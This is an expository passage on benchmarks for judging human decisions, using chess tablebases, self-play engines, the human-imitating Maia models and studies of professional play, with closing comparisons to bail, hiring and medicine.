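Adding a bias would be easier than removing one. Researchers could write stories in which people irrationally favour Tenits over Tanas, mix them into a small model's training text in varying amounts, and test whether the model comes to favour Tenits too. They could repeat this with larger models to find out whether greater ability weakens or strengthens a copied bias. The experiment would show how readily a model picks up a bias from its training text, but the anchoring in today's models might still have another cause.

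## Chess: comparing benchmarks with and without human data

Nobody seems to have trained a language model on text with one human bias removed, but chess programmers have built very strong programs that learn from no human games at all. Other researchers have trained similar programs only on human games. For positions with few pieces, computers have calculated the exact result of perfect play. Researchers can therefore compare all of these benchmarks on the same chess decisions and see whether leaving out human data helps.

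In chess, White and Black move in turn, and each game ends in a win, a loss or a draw. Players have numerical ratings that rise with good results. Most amateurs are rated between 1000 and 2000, and the world's best are around 2800. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half, a player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score about 0.91 per game.

### Positions with a known answer

A tablebase lists every possible position with few pieces and gives the result of each if both sides play perfectly. Programmers build it backwards, starting from every possible checkmate. A position is won if the player to move can reach one that is lost for the opponent, and lost if every move leads to one that is won for the opponent. They apply these rules repeatedly until no new wins or losses appear, and the remaining positions are draws. A tablebase contains no human judgements or estimates, so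 it does not share the biases of the players it is used to grade.

Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, used a tablebase for positions with up to six pieces. They drew on about 200 million online games between amateurs, who had three minutes each for a whole game, and a million tournament games between the world's strongest players. They defined a blunder as a move that worsens the result under perfect play, for example by turning a win into a draw. Excluding positions that were already lost left 24.6 million amateur moves and 880,000 moves by top players.

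Their main measure of difficulty, β, is the share of the available moves that are blunders. A player who picked at random would blunder at rate β. Real players do better, and a simple formula roughly fits their blunder rate:

blunder rate = β / (c − (c − 1)β),

where c is how many times more likely a player is to choose any given sound move than any given blunder. The best fit for c was about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the top players. If half of the moves are blunders, the formula gives a blunder rate of about 6% for amateurs and 1% for top players. If nine in ten are, the rates rise to 38% and 8%.

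The researchers then tried to predict whether an amateur would blunder. They used equal numbers of blunders and sound moves, so guessing would be right half the time. The last column shows the results when they compared only moves from the same position.

| Information used | Correct, all positions | Correct, same position |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the position | 75% | – |
| Players' ratings | 55% | 62% |
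| Time left | 53% | 54% |
| Ratings and time | – | 63% |
| All three | 75% | – |

Skill still matters. A player rated 1800 will almost always beat one rated 1200, because a small advantage on each move adds up over a game. But top players rated 2700 blundered more often in very dangerous positions than amateurs rated 1200 did in fairly safe ones. Even with a perfect benchmark, then, a court that ranked its judges by error rate could end up mostly measuring which judges got the hard cases.

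In a few common positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. Anderson and colleagues found no strategic reason for this, because the players had a forced win and gained nothing by giving it up. Stanovich and West proposed settling disputes about the right answer by looking at what the most able people say, but this method would fail in these positions.

### Engines that teach themselves

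Most chess positions have too many pieces for a tablebase, so players usually rely on an engine, a program that searches possible continuations and scores the positions it reaches. Stockfish, the best-known engine, long used scoring rules that human experts had written, such as rules about king safety. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced DeepMind's AlphaZero, which used neither such rules nor human games.

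AlphaZero's neural network starts with random weights. Given a position, it outputs a probability for each move and a forecast of the result. A search then looks further ahead along the promising moves and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice. The program plays games against itself this way, and the network learns to predict both the moves the search chose and who won. As the network improves, so do the searches it learns from. An open-source version called Leela Chess Zero can get from random moves to superhuman play in about 12 million games.

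Unlike a tablebase, such an engine only estimates the value of a position, and it can be badly wrong. *Chess AI* (2021) describes a puzzle in which the player to move can force checkmate. After examining 60 million positions, Leela gave that player at most a 5.9% chance of winning. It had spent 92.5% of its search on a different first move, partly because its network rated the winning move as unpromising.

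A program can also develop a weakness through its own training. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a program that was trained mostly without the ends of very long games, to save computing power. The program then often failed to win endings in which it was ahead. More of its games reached the length limit, up to 32% at the worst stage, and their unreliable results made later training worse. If such a program rates a winning ending as roughly equal, it will hardly penalise a person who throws the win away, so it would hide a common human error even though its weakness didn't come from human games.

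### Maia

In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) trained a network similar to Leela's on human games. The network, Maia, predicts the move a person will make rather than the best move. They trained nine versions for players rated from 1100 to 1900, each on 12 million games from the website Lichess. They left out the search because looking ahead made the predictions worse.

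Versions of Stockfish chose the same move as the human player 33% to 41% of the time, and the best version of Leela did so 46% of the time. Maia's rates ranged from 46% to 53%, and each version was most accurate for players rated close to those it was trained on. The version trained on players rated 1900 matched 53% of their moves but only 46% of the moves of players rated 1100.

Weakening Stockfish didn't make it play more like a person. Its strongest version was better than the weaker ones at predicting the moves of players at almost every level, including weak players. A benchmark can therefore be exactly as accurate as people overall and still make quite different mistakes. Such a benchmark describes people poorly, but the difference can be an advantage for catching their errors.

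McIlroy-Young and colleagues also trained separate networks to predict blunders in human games. Stockfish determined which moves were blunders, defined as those that cut a player's estimated chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. Given the position, the players' ratings and the time left, the best network was right 71.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Another network predicted whether more than 10% of players would blunder in a common position, and was right 76.9% of the time. Maia's own move predictions were much less useful for predicting blunders.

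*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the separate versions with one model that takes both players' ratings as input. The model's average match rate was 53.3%, about 2 percentage points above the best single version of Maia. It also gave a more believable picture of how people improve. In 27% of positions, the probability it gave to the correct move rose steadily with the player's rating, compared with 1% for the original Maia.

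*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, which correctly predicted 57.1% of players' moves in a newer set of fast games. On the same test, Maia-2 reached 52.0%, Maia 51.6%, and GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI language model, 53.7%. Part of the difference is because Maia-3 and GPT-3.5 were given the preceding moves and the other two models were not. No model can get close to 100%, because even the same player doesn't always make the same move in the same position.

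Monroe and colleagues also trained a network with the Maia-3 design on Leela's self-play games. That network made Leela more than 100 rating points stronger, and versions of Leela that used it won several tournaments in which Stockfish also competed. The same basic design can therefore imitate people very well or play at a superhuman level, depending largely on whose games it learns from.

All of these models describe the typical player at a given level, so an unusual style can look like an error when compared with them. Researchers can adapt the models to individual players. *Matilda* (2026) reports that this required at least 5,000 of a player's games with the original Maia, and that a newer method needs only about 20.

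### A model that blunders on purpose

Maia-2 also provides unusually clear evidence that a model can copy an error it is able to avoid. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) collects more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders when given a low rating as input but finds the best move when given a high one, with nothing else about the model changed.

They first checked whether the model loses information about the position at low ratings. They trained simple classifiers to read 172 facts about the board, such as whether a piece is under threat, from the numbers the network computes before choosing a move. The classifiers were about 96% accurate at every rating level. Then they retrained only the final layer, which turns those numbers into a move. At the lowest ratings, this raised the share of best moves on new positions from 14.4% to 82.8%.

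The retrained layers had learned from the correct moves, so some of the gain may come from new knowledge. But when the researchers trained a layer only on the numbers the model computes at its highest rating, most of the improvement carried over to low ratings. The result covers only positions the model could already solve at a high rating. Tang and colleagues had earlier found that Maia-2's internal information about which side stands better grows with the rating, so its low-rated play may also involve some loss of information.

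A more capable model would still make this kind of blunder, because training rewards it for reproducing human mistakes. A model trained on human data can contain the right answer even when it outputs a typical human mistake. In chess, researchers could retrieve the right answer because they had an independent source of correct moves to train on.

### One position, three verdicts

The benchmarks can rate the same move differently. Suppose White has three sensible options in a six-piece position. The figures in the table are invented, and the engine has no access to the tablebase.

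| White's move | Result with perfect play | Engine's estimate of White's score | Similar players who choose it, according to Maia | White's average score against people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a pawn | Draw | 0.50 | 10% | 0.50 |
| Give check | Draw | 0.38 | 30% | 0.65 |
| Capture a pawn | Loss | 0.46 | 60% | 0.20 |

According to the tablebase, only the capture is a mistake. The engine misses the forced loss after the capture, so a user who counted any move that lowers the engine's evaluation by at least 0.10 as a mistake would fault only the check. Maia predicts moves rather than judging them, but someone who counted any move chosen by fewer than 20% of players as a mistake would fault only the push. The capture therefore passes both the engine and Maia tests, even though it loses the game.

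The last column complicates this. After the check, Black has to find a difficult reply, and three opponents in ten fail and lose. The rest draw, so White scores 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65 on average. The tablebase rates the check and the push as equally good, but a player who wants to win should prefer the check. Anderson and colleagues mention that one could count the less testing of two drawing moves as a softer kind of blunder, though they kept to the stricter definition. On the softer definition, the push is a mistake because it gives up winning chances, regardless of how rarely players choose it.

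### An engine of equal strength

Comparing people with a superhuman engine mostly shows that they are weaker than the engine. Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners (2020), in *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality*, instead compared professional players with an engine of about their own strength. This is one way to apply the idea that a fair standard should allow for limited computation.

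They used 106,391 moves from tournaments between 2014 and 2017, by players rated at least 2500. For each position, they also recorded the move chosen by a version of Stockfish that they had weakened to a rating of about 2700. They then used a much stronger version, rated about 3150, to measure how much worse each move was than the stronger version's own choice, in units equal to the value of a pawn. If the person's move lost 0.1 pawns and the weaker engine's lost 0.3, the person had beaten the benchmark by 0.2. In 60% of positions, the two did equally well.

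When the professionals departed from the benchmark, they often improved on it. When they were behind by more than half a pawn, they were 3.1 percentage points more likely to beat the benchmark than in a level position, and 2.5 points less likely to fall short of it. When they were ahead, they were 7.9 points more likely to fall short. Each extra hour on the clock made them 3.9 points more likely to beat the benchmark. In complicated positions, they beat it more often and also fell short of it more often.

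Faster moves differed from the benchmark more often but had better results. Strittmatter and colleagues attribute this to intuition and experience. Players did worse when they were short of time, so the finding doesn't mean that hurrying helps. They probably move quickly when they recognise what to do.

The finding about players who are behind depends on the measure. They beat the benchmark more often, but did slightly worse overall when the researchers measured the size of the gaps in pawns. Some apparent mistakes by players who were ahead may have been sensible. A player with a winning position may choose a simple, safe move that is just as likely to win, even though the engine scores it a little lower.

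Both the benchmark and the scorer were versions of Stockfish, so they could share errors, and a person who found a better move would then be marked wrong. The results were similar when the researchers used two versions of Komodo, an engine with a different style, but those could share errors too. Still, a method that treated every departure from an equally good benchmark as an error would have penalised many of the professionals' best moves.

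### Equal for engines, unequal for people

Even a correct evaluation may leave out something that matters to people. In a July study, *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, Park (2026) examined 1,661 common opening positions that Stockfish scores within a tenth of a pawn of equality. Leela's evaluations agreed for all but one. Park then looked at how Lichess games from October 2025 that reached these positions ended, allowing for the players' ratings.

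One side often did better than the ratings predicted. The typical difference, or skew, was only about 2 percentage points of White's score, favouring White in some positions and Black in others. To rule out chance, Park randomly divided the players into two groups and measured each position's skew in each group. Among positions from the same family of openings, a position whose skew was 1 point larger in the first group had a skew about 0.69 points larger in the second. Measurement noise caused most of the shortfall from 1. The pattern also held in games from June 2026.

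In 71 positions, the skew was at least 5 points in the same direction in both groups. A 5-point skew is about equivalent to a 50-point rating advantage. The side that did worse in these positions also took longer to move, averaging 4.2 seconds compared with 2.5 for the other side.

The positions may be harder for one side to play. But players choose their openings, and those on the favoured side may have studied the line beforehand, which would also explain why they move faster. Park can't separate these explanations with his data, and he plans an experiment in which players are assigned to positions at random.

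The skew matters for judging decisions under either explanation. Suppose a player can steer the game into one of two positions that the engine rates as equal, but people score 55% from the first and 45% from the second. Against a human opponent, choosing the second lowers the player's expected score by 10 percentage points. A benchmark that includes human data can detect this difference, while one that assumes perfect play can't. Leaving out human data therefore makes a benchmark better for identifying the objectively best move, but worse for identifying the move that will work against people.

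### What other fields lack

Self-play works in chess because the rules determine what follows from any move, including moves nobody has tried. No such rules determine whether a released defendant will come to court, so a program can't learn this through self-play. A simulator would have to learn how defendants behave from court records, which don't show whether the people judges jailed would have come to court, so the judges' decisions would still shape it.

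Both players and the engine also see the whole board, so a player who departs from the engine's choice may have better judgement but never better information about the position. Judges and recruiters, by contrast, may know something that a model doesn't.

Chess players also roughly agree on the goal. They all prefer a win to a draw and a draw to a loss, although the tournament situation may determine how much risk a player should take to win. In bail decisions, by contrast, people disagree about how to weigh missed court dates against jail, and this affects every case near the threshold. Employers disagree about what makes a good employee, and they usually measure performance by asking managers, whose opinions may contain the bias that a benchmark should detect.

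Medical diagnosis is closer to chess, because a biopsy can often show whether a doctor was right about a tumour. Anderson and colleagues suggest asking whether diagnostic errors depend more on the doctor's experience or on the difficulty of the case. But doctors don't order a biopsy for every patient, so some outcomes are still missing. Choosing a treatment is further from chess, because one patient may accept a harsh therapy for a few more months of life and another may refuse it without either making a mistake.
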